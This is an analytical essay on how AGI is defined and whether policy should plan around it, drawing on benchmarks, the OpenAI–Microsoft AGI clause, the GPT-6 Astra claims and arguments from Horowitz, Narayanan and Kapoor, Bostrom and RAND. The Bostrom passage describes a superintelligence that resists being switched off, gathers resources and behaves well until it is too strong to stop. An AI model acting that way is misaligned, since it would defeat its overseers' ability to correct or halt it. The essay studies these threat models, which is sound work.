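GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning. It got 2 out of 2 for deduction, 2 out of 4 for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), 2 out of 2 for understanding what other people know, and 1 out of 1 for planning. It got 0 out of 1 for adaptation, which tests whether it can work out an unstated sorting rule when told only "right" or "wrong". For memory retrieval, it got 4 out of 6 for fluency and 0 out of 4 for avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements). Its total across the ten components is 9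 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57.

A person has to do the grading, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may arrive at different totals. They also acknowledge that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. The weights matter a great deal for current models. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, so a model that proves theorems no human could prove gets no more credit than one that is very good at calculus. Eliminating hallucinations would be worth 4 points, while a perfect sense of rhythm and perfect musical judgment would together be worth 2. Many employers would surely pay more for the former.

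A score of 100 per cent is also harder to reach than the definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that it represents mastery of everything tested, which is much more than having a college degree. A well-educated adult who has forgotten calculus and cannot keep a beat would score below the AGI level on this test.

The larger weakness is in the total, because adding the components lets strengths hide a crippling gap. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 while being unable to store any new memory, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. GPT-5's score of 57 therefore does not mean that it was 57 per cent of the way to AGI. Multiplying the components is not obviously better, because it treats a system with one gap as if it could do nothing. GPT-5 would score zero under that method, since one of its component scores is zero.

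People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call what the scores have in common "general intelligence". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to the psychological research. Because human abilities are correlated in this way, a short exam is informative about a person. Someone who can prove a difficult theorem, for example, can almost certainly remember what a colleague told them yesterday. The same inference fails for AI, so success on a few hard tests is much weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person.

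Developers can also work around a weakness without removing it, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". A model that cannot form lasting memories can reread a long record of its previous work, and one that gets facts wrong can search the web. They argue that such methods are inefficient and give a brittle illusion of generality. The criticism is fair when a workaround fails, but people also rely on notebooks and libraries, and a customer whose work gets done has little reason to care where the memory is kept.

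### When a contract depended on AGI

For several years, a large amount of money depended on a definition of AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces the wording to July 2019, when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI. OpenAI said then that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner, which implied that AGI itself would be excluded from the deal.

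Under OpenAI's earlier contract with Microsoft, only OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had arrived, which could have cut Microsoft off from later models, according to Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation*. This was uncomfortable for Microsoft because OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration that its own board controlled.

A 2023 agreement made the condition more concrete. According to The Decoder, which cites a report by The Information, it defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most commercially valuable work and can generate the maximum returns owed to early investors, around $100 billion. Commentators often shortened this to the claim that AGI meant $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object to equating AGI with economic value because the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. That is a good objection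 to treating profit as a sufficient condition, but profit makes more sense as an additional requirement, since it protected Microsoft from a declaration of AGI based only on impressive demonstrations.

Under the next version, which Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Less now depended on the result, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and would include models made after AGI. But verification would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise have lasted until 2030. The announcement did not name the panel or give the definition of AGI it would use. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the procedure had not changed.

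Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the condition. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, its licence runs to 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and the technology site The Verge both concluded that the clause no longer applied.

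Two companies with a shared commercial interest and skilled lawyers tried using a board's judgment, a profit threshold and a panel of experts to determine when AGI had been reached, and finally chose fixed dates instead. Their experience gives some support to the criticism that AGI is too vague a term for policy, but a contract can fail for many reasons, and the companies also wanted more freedom to work with others.

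Just over four months after the clause ended, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the AGI era had begun, and no panel had to rule on the claim. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI no longer had a contractual trigger and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Siegler calls AGI a marketing term. The end of the clause makes that view easier to accept, because OpenAI could now use the word without starting a dispute with its largest partner. It also removed one reason to be suspicious of the claim, since OpenAI could no longer escape its obligations by saying that AGI had arrived.

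### AlphaGo, AlphaFold and a frontier model

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, is clearly narrow AI. Morris and colleagues put it at Level 4 in the narrow column, beside Deep Blue, which IBM calls superhuman. It does almost no economically valuable work, so it doesn't meet the charter's definition of AGI. The test devised by Hendrycks and colleagues has little to do with peak ability. AlphaGo accepts only Go positions, so it would score zero, 27 points below GPT-4.

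AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is at the top level of the narrow column. It also fails the charter's test and would score zero out of 100. Unlike AlphaGo, it does something of great economic value, so a definition based on profit alone might eventually count a product like it as AGI. Only the word "most" excludes it from the charter's definition. Neither AlphaGo nor AlphaFold is therefore AGI under any of the main definitions, although the definitions rate the two systems' abilities differently.

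People disagree about whether the frontier models of December 2026, which can prove theorems but may guess when they do not know a fact, are narrow AI or AGI. Most of the argument about AGI has been about GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model helped to improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. The model also scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematical problems.

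How often Astra makes things up is less clear. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's launch post first gave its hallucination rate as 4.2 per cent, then as 2 per cent, then as 4.2 per cent again. Any such figure also depends on the questions, because a model that always guesses will seldom be wrong if they are easy.

Astra's mathematics belongs at one of the top levels of the grid, but its overall rating depends on its other abilities. Its guessing counts against it, because recognising the limits of one's knowledge is among the metacognitive abilities that Morris and colleagues require. Astra could still qualify as Competent AGI, since the grid asks only for competence at *most* tasks, but Morris and colleagues left open how many failures to allow, so a strict reader could disagree.

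For Hendrycks and colleagues, only a full score of 100 counts as AGI. A model that guesses loses up to 4 points, and one that cannot retain what it learns loses 10, so a model that loses the full amount for both faults could score at most 86. There seems to be no published score for Astra. The website of *A Definition of AGI* still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, shortly before Astra's launch. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, finds that the systems of 2025 were not AGI by tests of this type, because the tests require parity with people across the whole range of abilities.

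Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, how much guessing matters depends on the job. It would be disastrous in accounting and nearly harmless in writing advertising slogans. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Neither score measures what share of human work the model does better than people, and the AutomationBench score hardly suggests that it does better at most of it. On these results, Astra has not met the charter's definition.

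The line between narrow AI and AGI also depends on what counts as one system. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that a stronger internal model had produced the proof and that Astra was used to formalise and verify it. A company's systems can together have a very broad range of abilities even if none of them is AGI on its own.

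### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

Brockman was cautious at the press briefing, where he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that its era had begun. Elsewhere he went further, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, made the most emphatic claim on 6 September, when he posted "AGI has arrived." Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that the psychologist Gary Marcus, a co-author of the Hendrycks definition, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". AGI Society likewise found that neither executive had specified a definition, test or threshold. Both executives also sell products that become more attractive if AGI exists.

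Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, has a much better argument for the same conclusion, which he restated to Musser in September. He says generality is independent of the level of intelligence. Developers train a language model on only one task, predicting the next word, but a model can't do that well without absorbing a good deal of knowledge about the world. People can then ask it to do an open-ended range of things. He concludes that AGI arrived with language models several years ago and that only their skill has improved since.

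One possible objection is that language and reasoning are separate in people, since brain damage can take away someone's speech without affecting their chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation, which seems right as far as their behaviour goes. Morris and colleagues raised a more serious objection when Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig first made the case in 2023. They agreed that generality was crucial but said that a model that attempts mathematics without being reliably correct is not yet general enough. That objection is now much weaker for mathematics, because the best models do research in it, but it still applies to factual reliability.

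The most persuasive statement on the other side comes from ARC Prize, a foundation that could have declared success but did not. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 test puts a system into unfamiliar, turn-based games without instructions, so the system has to explore, work out the goal and plan. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's score depended on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features to preserve its hidden reasoning from one step to the next.

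A 37-point gap is large for a change in how a model remembers things, and it fits the complaint by Hendrycks and colleagues that memory is the weak point. But the higher score is a real result too. With the more helpful harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of the levels, though ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in this kind of efficiency.

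ARC Prize nevertheless wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and the foundation had warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Because of that warning, its refusal is hard to dismiss as a change of standards after the fact. Still, if passing a test never counts as reaching AGI, the tests cannot show when AGI has arrived. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, and most people would do badly at both.

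Forrester makes a similar complaint about a test that Marcus devised with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, in which success at eight of ten difficult tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Forrester says that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, and argues that AGI already exists, at a barely competent level.

Two pioneers of AGI research also told Musser that current systems do not qualify. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet or use so much computing power. This objection to how the models learn matters only under definitions of AGI that include efficiency, such as ARC Prize's. Ben Goertzel, who has been using Astra, finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The missing spark may be a real limitation, but the rest of his complaint is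 odd, because a machine that can do what an expert can do, but faster, sounds a lot like human-level AI.

AGI is ordinarily defined as human-level ability at most intellectual tasks. By that definition, it is reasonable to say in December 2026 that the best models qualify, though nobody has demonstrated it. Judging by the published evidence, no model yet meets the charter's definition or the one by Hendrycks and colleagues. More testing could settle whether Astra is reliable enough for a given job, but not whether AGI requires superiority to humans at work, competence at most tasks or the absence of any serious gap, because that depends on how people choose to define the term.

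The strategic consequences may not depend on where AGI begins. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "Recursive AI", which could do all AI research and development without people, and from AI that could run major cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They say either could arrive before or after AGI. A model with no sense of rhythm and a poor memory for conversations might still automate AI research, and the argument that a small lead could become a decisive advantage depends on that ability.

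## The argument for leaving AGI out of policy

Some analysts respond to the confusion over AGI by leaving it out of their policy proposals. They want governments to concentrate on AI that companies and armies can use now or soon, and to give little weight to machines that might match people at nearly everything. The political scientist Michael Horowitz made this choice explicitly in 2018, and the US government had made a similar one in 2016.

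### Horowitz's choice of scope

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) described AI as a continuum from narrow AI, such as AlphaGo, to a superintelligent AGI that could think for itself and solve a broad class of problems. Between the two, Horowitz put "transformative AI", which goes beyond a single narrow task but falls short of superintelligence.

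The article is about narrow AI. Its examples include Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to automate the analysis of drone video, as well as drone swarms and battle-management software that combines several narrow systems. Horowitz focused on narrow applications because he thought they were the most likely to affect armies, and through them the balance of power, over the next two decades. His other reason was that experts disagreed about whether an AGI that could outpace people would emerge in the short to medium term or was still hundreds of years away.

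Narrow AI's likely effect on armies is a good reason to study it. Experts' disagreement about when AGI will arrive is a weaker reason to leave AGI out, because if they cannot agree whether it is ten years away or three hundred, nobody can rule out ten. Horowitz was only choosing the scope of an article and could leave AGI to other scholars, but a government that leaves it out of its plans will still have to deal with it if it comes.

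The continuum also groups AGI with superintelligence at the far end, which makes AGI seem more remote than most definitions do. Today's frontier models fit best in the middle category, transformative AI, which Horowitz introduced and then set aside.

### The 2016 report

The National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) in the last months of Barack Obama's presidency. In a cover letter, two senior White House officials called it "very unlikely" that machines would show broadly applicable intelligence comparable to people's within 20 years. The council wrote that "General AI", its name for AGI, was at least decades away, and described this as the consensus of private-sector experts. However, a footnote in the report gives expert estimates from 2030 to centuries from now, a wide range for a consensus.

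The council's best-known conclusion is that worries about a future superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", though it accepted that prudence required some attention to the possibility. Its main argument was that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. In both cases, the government should work on today's privacy, security and safety problems and pay for research on longer-term ones.

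If the same policies make sense whether or not AGI is near, policymakers do not need to know when it will come. This premise was plausible in 2016, when the measures under discussion were mostly research, hiring and safety engineering. It is less plausible now that a senator has asked Congress to pause advanced AI, a measure that makes little sense unless the fears have some basis. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who share much of the council's outlook, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. If they are right, the two futures call for different policies, and a government has to judge which is more likely.

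The report noted that many people compared the promise of AI to the effects of mobile computing. *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016) instead compared it to the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. Hibbard suspected that officials had knowingly understated AI's impact to avoid alarming the public. That is only a guess about their motives, but the comparison with mobile computing now looks too modest.

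### Four premises

The general argument for leaving AGI out of policy has four premises:

1. Governments should make policy for what is likely to happen within their planning horizon.
2. Within that horizon, narrow AI is likely to matter a great deal, while the arrival of AGI is uncertain.
3. A goal that nobody can define cannot guide policy.
4. Attention to AGI comes at the expense of adopting AI and of dealing with the harm it already does.

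The conclusion is that governments should make policy for narrow AI and leave AGI out. The premises about planning and timing support that conclusion only when combined. The complaints about vagueness and cost do not depend on timing, so someone who expects AGI in five years could still accept them.

*The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, defends a version of all four arguments. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI*, a commentary published in the summer of 2025 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, relies on the arguments about vagueness and cost. Narayanan and Kapoor accept both of those arguments, but they offer a theory about how slowly technology spreads instead of a forecast about AGI.

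Those who make this argument hold that AGI should not drive policy, which is a weaker claim than that policy should leave it out. Horowitz and Kahn say that officials should keep thinking about AGI but should not pursue it at the expense of near-term adoption. Horowitz, whose 2018 article set AGI aside, is also a series editor of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND volume.

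### Planning for what is likely

Horowitz and Kahn want the United States to treat its AI race with China as a marathon. They argue that if the competition is likely to last a generation, officials should think more about adopting each advance quickly and less about AI's "speculative potential".

The main objection is that governments often prepare for events that are unlikely in any given year, such as pandemics and nuclear war, because the harm would be so great. A 5 per cent chance of losing a trillion dollars has the same expected cost as the certain loss of 50 billion. Also, if a country needs ten years to train inspectors, secure its data centres and negotiate a treaty, it cannot wait to start until AGI is probably two years away.

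A sceptic can reply that this reasoning would justify preparing for any imaginable disaster, since nobody can measure the small probabilities involved. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's index of their essays, lists one from 2024 whose title calls probabilities of existential risk from AI "too unreliable to inform policy". That is a fair complaint about precise figures, but a poor reason to treat AGI like an alien invasion, because several of the world's richest companies are trying to build AGI and some of their executives say that it has arrived. The premise about planning is therefore reasonable only if "likely" means likely enough, given the stakes, to be worth preparing for.

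### When AGI will come

As evidence of uncertainty, Horowitz cited a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Horowitz wrote that only half of the researchers believed AI would be able to write a best-selling book by 2049. The researchers actually gave probabilities, and their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of being able to do so by that year. The difference does not affect Horowitz's point that the experts were very unsure.

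Other answers support that point better. The researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at all tasks within 45 years, but a 50% chance of automating all jobs within 120 years. Jobs are made up of tasks, so it is hard to see how both forecasts could be right. Asking about jobs instead of tasks moved the answer by 75 years, which suggests that respondents had no firm view.

Some of the forecasts can now be checked. The researchers gave AI an even chance of routinely proving publishable theorems, and choosing which ones to prove, by around 2060. Current systems may not yet do this routinely and without direction, but they have already proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so 2060 looks far too late. But the researchers were too optimistic about robots, expecting one to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022. Errors in both directions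 are a reason to distrust any confident date, including "at least decades".

The survey that sceptics cited most in 2025 came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. According to Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, the AAAI asked 475 AI researchers whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, and 76 per cent thought this unlikely or very unlikely. That figure does not fully support Salvaggio's title, because the question was about a method and not about when AGI would arrive. A researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI by 2030 from some new approach. Companies had also stopped relying on scale alone by then. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, had learned by trial and error to search the web and use other tools as part of its reasoning.

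Progress in AI models has weakened the case for waiting. In 2025 Horowitz and Kahn wrote that the most advanced language models still had many of the problems of 2022: shallow reasoning, brittle generalisation, hallucinations, and a lack of long-term memory, continual learning and real awareness of their own thinking. Memory and hallucinations are still problems, but it is hard to call reasoning "shallow" in systems that solve famous problems in mathematics. City Journal reports that by the end of 2025 some technology commentators on X had decided that AGI was here, after updates to Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, let it complete complex programming tasks with far less supervision. The claim was no longer absurd, though enthusiasm on social media is weak evidence for it.

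The timing premise is still true in that the arrival of AGI is uncertain. AGI has already arrived by some loose definitions and could be decades away by strict ones. But in 2016 the council made the stronger claim that AGI was at least decades away, and the evidence no longer supports that much confidence.

### A goal without a definition

Even a government that expected AGI soon might find it useless as a goal. Horowitz and Kahn write that nobody agrees where the finish line is, and that this makes any policy of reaching it "inherently dubious". The CNAS commentary calls AGI "an arbitrary term". Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, complains that definitions are "all over the map". *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, illustrates the problem by defining AGI as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains,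 which most writers would call superintelligence.

Salvaggio gives an example of how the meaning of AGI can shift within a single conversation. The journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had been President Biden's special adviser on AI. At first, AGI meant systems that could do basically anything a person could do behind a computer, "but better". It then meant "extraordinarily capable" systems, then systems that could do almost any cognitive task, and finally systems that could replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio points out that the last description could apply to calculators and automatic telephone switchboards.

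However, governments often make policy about vaguely defined things. The National Science and Technology Council acknowledged that AI itself had no universally accepted definition, and still made recommendations about it. Whether vagueness matters depends on how a policy uses the term. A law that applies once a company has built AGI needs a test that a court can use, but a research programme on the effects of AGI does not.

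Narayanan and Kapoor make a deeper objection in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay in their newsletter. They compare AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because an explosion is impossible to miss and its effects are immediate. They argue that AGI would be neither obvious when it arrived nor immediate in its effects, and that a better definition would not solve this. Whether a system meets a definition based on economic effects, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, depends as much on the world as on the system. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it experiment on people. A definition based on humanlike understanding depends on something inside the system that researchers do not know how to observe. One based on test scores encourages companies to build systems that pass the tests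 without being useful.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees that the term has become unhelpful but draws a different lesson. Toner describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud". When AI was far from the cloud, people could point in its general direction and understand each other. The best systems are now inside it, past some definitions and well short of others. Toner proposes naming the particular milestone that would change things and explaining why. Examples include AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that could do without people because it no longer needs them to supply its energy and chips.

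This is a good reply to the vagueness argument, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of it. They want early warning of recursive self-improvement, which they treat as separate from AGI. Officials can prepare for automated AI research without using the term "AGI". The vagueness argument therefore gives them a reason to drop the term, but not to ignore the machines people use it to describe.

### What attention to AGI costs

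Horowitz and Kahn fear that the United States could keep producing "the world's fanciest models" and still fall behind countries that use AI better. They propose AI training for public employees, better government data systems, billions of dollars for procurement, and more computing resources for university researchers. They cite estimates that more than 80 per cent of AI projects fail to deliver results, and industry surveys in which 88 per cent of pilot projects never reach production.

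These figures show that adoption is difficult, but not that attention to AGI makes it more difficult. Political speeches about superintelligence do not cause companies' pilot projects to fail. To show that this attention does harm, Horowitz and Kahn would need evidence that it had moved money, chips or skilled people away from adoption.

How much, if anything, an AGI policy takes away from adoption depends on the policy. Horowitz and Kahn mention a congressional commission's 2024 call for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, which could compete with adoption for engineers and electricity. They also mention a Senate bill to create a Pentagon steering committee on AGI, which would mostly take up officials' time. Private companies pay for most frontier research, so the government does not usually have to choose between funding a frontier model and training civil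 servants.

Horowitz and Kahn further weaken their argument by conceding that some of the best policies for AI leadership today will also bring more advanced systems sooner. Their examples are public investment in technology under the CHIPS and Science Act and in power infrastructure. Such spending involves little trade-off between leading in AI today and developing more advanced systems.

Other critics are more concerned about present harms. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of imminent AGI is "tilting the scales" in debates about how AI affects society. Salvaggio describes one way this can happen, which he calls "generality debt", where people put off a decision because they expect a future machine to make it for them. His example is experts who accept rising energy use in the hope that AGI will tell the world how to solve the climate crisis. This harm is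 more believable than the one Horowitz and Kahn describe, because the expectation of AGI itself causes the delay. Salvaggio also reports that 77 per cent of the researchers in the AAAI survey would put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

The two groups of critics disagree about what should receive attention instead of AGI. Horowitz and Kahn want the government to adopt AI faster, while the AI Now Institute wants to contest the direction AI is taking. An official who agreed with both groups about ignoring AGI would still have to decide whether to buy more AI or restrict it.

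Present and future concerns also compete less than the premise assumes. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they are working on a joint statement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. They consider shared ground on policy more important than agreement about the future. Independent testing and better cybersecurity, for instance, are useful against both current and future failures.

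### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make an argument that, unlike the timing premise, does not depend on the arrival of AGI being uncertain. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they separate four steps that people often conflate: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms decide to use the products, and the use spreads through society as organisations, habits and laws adjust. Each step has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in the laboratory does not produce an equally sudden change in the economy. Most of the benefits and risks of AI come only when somebody deploys it.

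Their historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly appeared in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric one. The gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also required training and managing workers differently.

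They find similar delays with AI. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. In medicine, a tool from the software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this give hospitals a good reason to adopt new systems slowly, however capable they seem.

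The advantage of this argument is that rapid progress in AI does not refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor were puzzled when interest in their essay rose after the disappointing launch of GPT-5, because they had never predicted that capabilities would stop improving. For the same reason, a machine that proves famous theorems is not evidence against their view. Only rapid change across the economy would show that they were wrong.

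*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. That seems logically right. A capable AI agent could do some of the work of fitting itself into a business, whereas electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them. But an agent could not pass a law or make a hospital director trust it. How quickly AI spreads will depend on how much of the delay comes from work that machines can do and how much comes from waiting for people, and nobody has measured this well.

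The argument also has an important gap because Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI, which they say involves classified capabilities and unique dynamics that need deeper study. Horowitz's original subject was military power, so analysts of US-China rivalry cannot simply use the normal-technology argument to complete his. An army at war may accept failures that a hospital would not. A cyberattack requires only the attacker to have adopted AI, and the victim's slow institutions may increase the damage.

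### Replacing "narrow" with "existing"

The argument's most obvious problem in 2026 is that a policy limited to narrow AI would leave out ChatGPT, the coding agents that companies use every day, and the general-purpose models inside many specialised products. The argument's defenders could avoid this by saying that governments should make policy for existing AI, however general, and leave out hypothetical systems.

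Most of the argument still holds after the change. Existing AI will clearly matter within any planning horizon, and the points about adoption and present harms apply to a chatbot as well as to a factory inspection system. But the argument becomes harder to defend in two ways. First, in 2016 the council could write that a "broad chasm" seemed to separate narrow AI from AGI, so a government could deal with one and ignore the other. Nobody can describe a similar chasm between existing AI and AGI when some definitions already count existing models as AGI. Second, existing AI keeps changing. A policy written in 2018 for the AI of that year would not have covered chatbots, and an army that buys equipment to last twenty years has to consider what AI will exist halfway through.

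The remaining claim, that governments should not build their policy around a sudden jump in what AI can do, is more defensible. Its opponents would then have to show that such a jump is likely enough to plan for, whether or not the system that makes it is called AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor have made the change openly, saying that their views cover everything people call AI. In *AGI is not a milestone* they tell policymakers to promote the productive and safe spread of AI, "including of existing AI". Horowitz and Kahn have made the change in practice by recommending that government employees use general AI systems as well as ones tailored to their jobs. They point out that OpenAI and Anthropic offer agencies their language models almost free. They do not say how this affects the boundary that Horowitz drew in 2018. The CNAS commentary never limits itself to narrow AI, and CNAS has since published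 work by Daniel Remler that calls advanced Chinese AI systems a serious and growing threat to American security. A person can, without contradiction, worry about the most capable models and consider "AGI" a useless name for them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view of recursive self-improvement has also shifted in emphasis. In 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to it and that it would not lead to superintelligence anyway, because the obstacles to powerful AI lie largely outside the AI system itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement, and said that people should take the possibility seriously. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*.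 They still expect AI's effects to be limited more by the speed of human and organisational change than by progress in capabilities, but they now include the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the topics on which society needs evidence.

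## The argument for putting AGI at the centre of policy

People who want governments to plan around AGI often share the sceptics' uncertainty about it. The 2025 essay in The Dispatch concedes that nobody knows how to define AGI, whether it is possible or whether people could control it. It still concludes that policymakers should take precautions against the worst outcomes. The argument behind that conclusion has three premises:

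1. AGI may arrive within the period for which governments plan.
2. Its effects would differ in kind from those of narrow AI.
3. Institutions need years to prepare for effects of that kind.

So AGI deserves attention now, even if its arrival is uncertain.

The premise about timing is easy to accept, since even someone who thinks AGI probably won't come can agree that it may. At a January 2026 discussion of AGI's global risks, reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants disagreed widely about when AGI might arrive. Several noted that expert forecasts had shortened over time, and took this as a reason to plan early. Forecasts that change so much are not very reliable, but that is hardly a reason to put off planning until there are better ones.

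The premise about institutions has the best evidence. In 2022 the Pentagon assigned one of its offices to oversee the responsible use of AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. A department that has not fully staffed its oversight of existing AI after four years is unlikely to organise a response to AGI within a few months.

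The argument also assumes that preparation would help, though its proponents seldom say so. The military article *Strong Artificial Intelligence* predicts "immediate and total disruption" to strategic thought within about a decade, from a technology that conventional strategic and military frameworks cannot manage. If that were right, there would be little point in hiring officials and rehearsing crises. The case for preparation is strongest if AGI changes a great deal but leaves governments able to respond.

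### From Bostrom to Aschenbrenner

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, made the argument famous in *Superintelligence* (2014). The book opens with a fable about sparrows who want to raise an owl chick as a helper, but put off learning how to tame owls because finding an egg will be hard enough. Bostrom argued that we can infer little about a machine's goals from its intelligence, and that a machine with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. A badly designed superintelligence might also behave well until it was too strong to stop. People would therefore have to learn how to control such a machine before building it, because they might not get a second attempt.

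Bostrom wrote mostly about superintelligence and only secondarily about states. Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), also written at Oxford, turned the worry about superintelligence into a research programme for political scientists. Dafoe named four sources of catastrophe: superhuman systems that do not share human values, war between great powers, totalitarian government that nobody can remove, and competition that gradually erodes what people care about. Only the first clearly requires AGI or something beyond it. A narrow system that was very good at finding hidden missile launchers, for example, could make nuclear war more likely.

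Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, addressed the argument to the United States in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimated that AI had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a clever secondary-school pupil in four years. Extrapolating the growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, he expected another jump of that size by 2027. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his conclusion that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". That date has held up much better than the US government's 2016 judgment that AGI was at least decades away.

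Aschenbrenner expected AGI to automate AI research and so lead quickly to superintelligence. He thought a lead of months might then be decisive, and that the US government would end up running the effort itself. He wanted AI companies to protect their secrets from Chinese spies immediately. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he proposed offering China a share of the benefits if it accepted limits on the technology.

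### RAND's five problems

RAND's version of the argument relies on much weaker claims. In *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that AGI was plausible and its consequences so profound that the government should plan for it. He asked what officials would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human programmers. The testimony was based on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd.

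AGI might suddenly give a country a weapon that its rivals could not counter, which Mitre lists under "wonder weapons". For example, a system might be so good at finding weaknesses in an enemy's computer defences that its first cyberattack would leave the enemy unable to launch one in return. Even the prospect of such a weapon could speed up a race.

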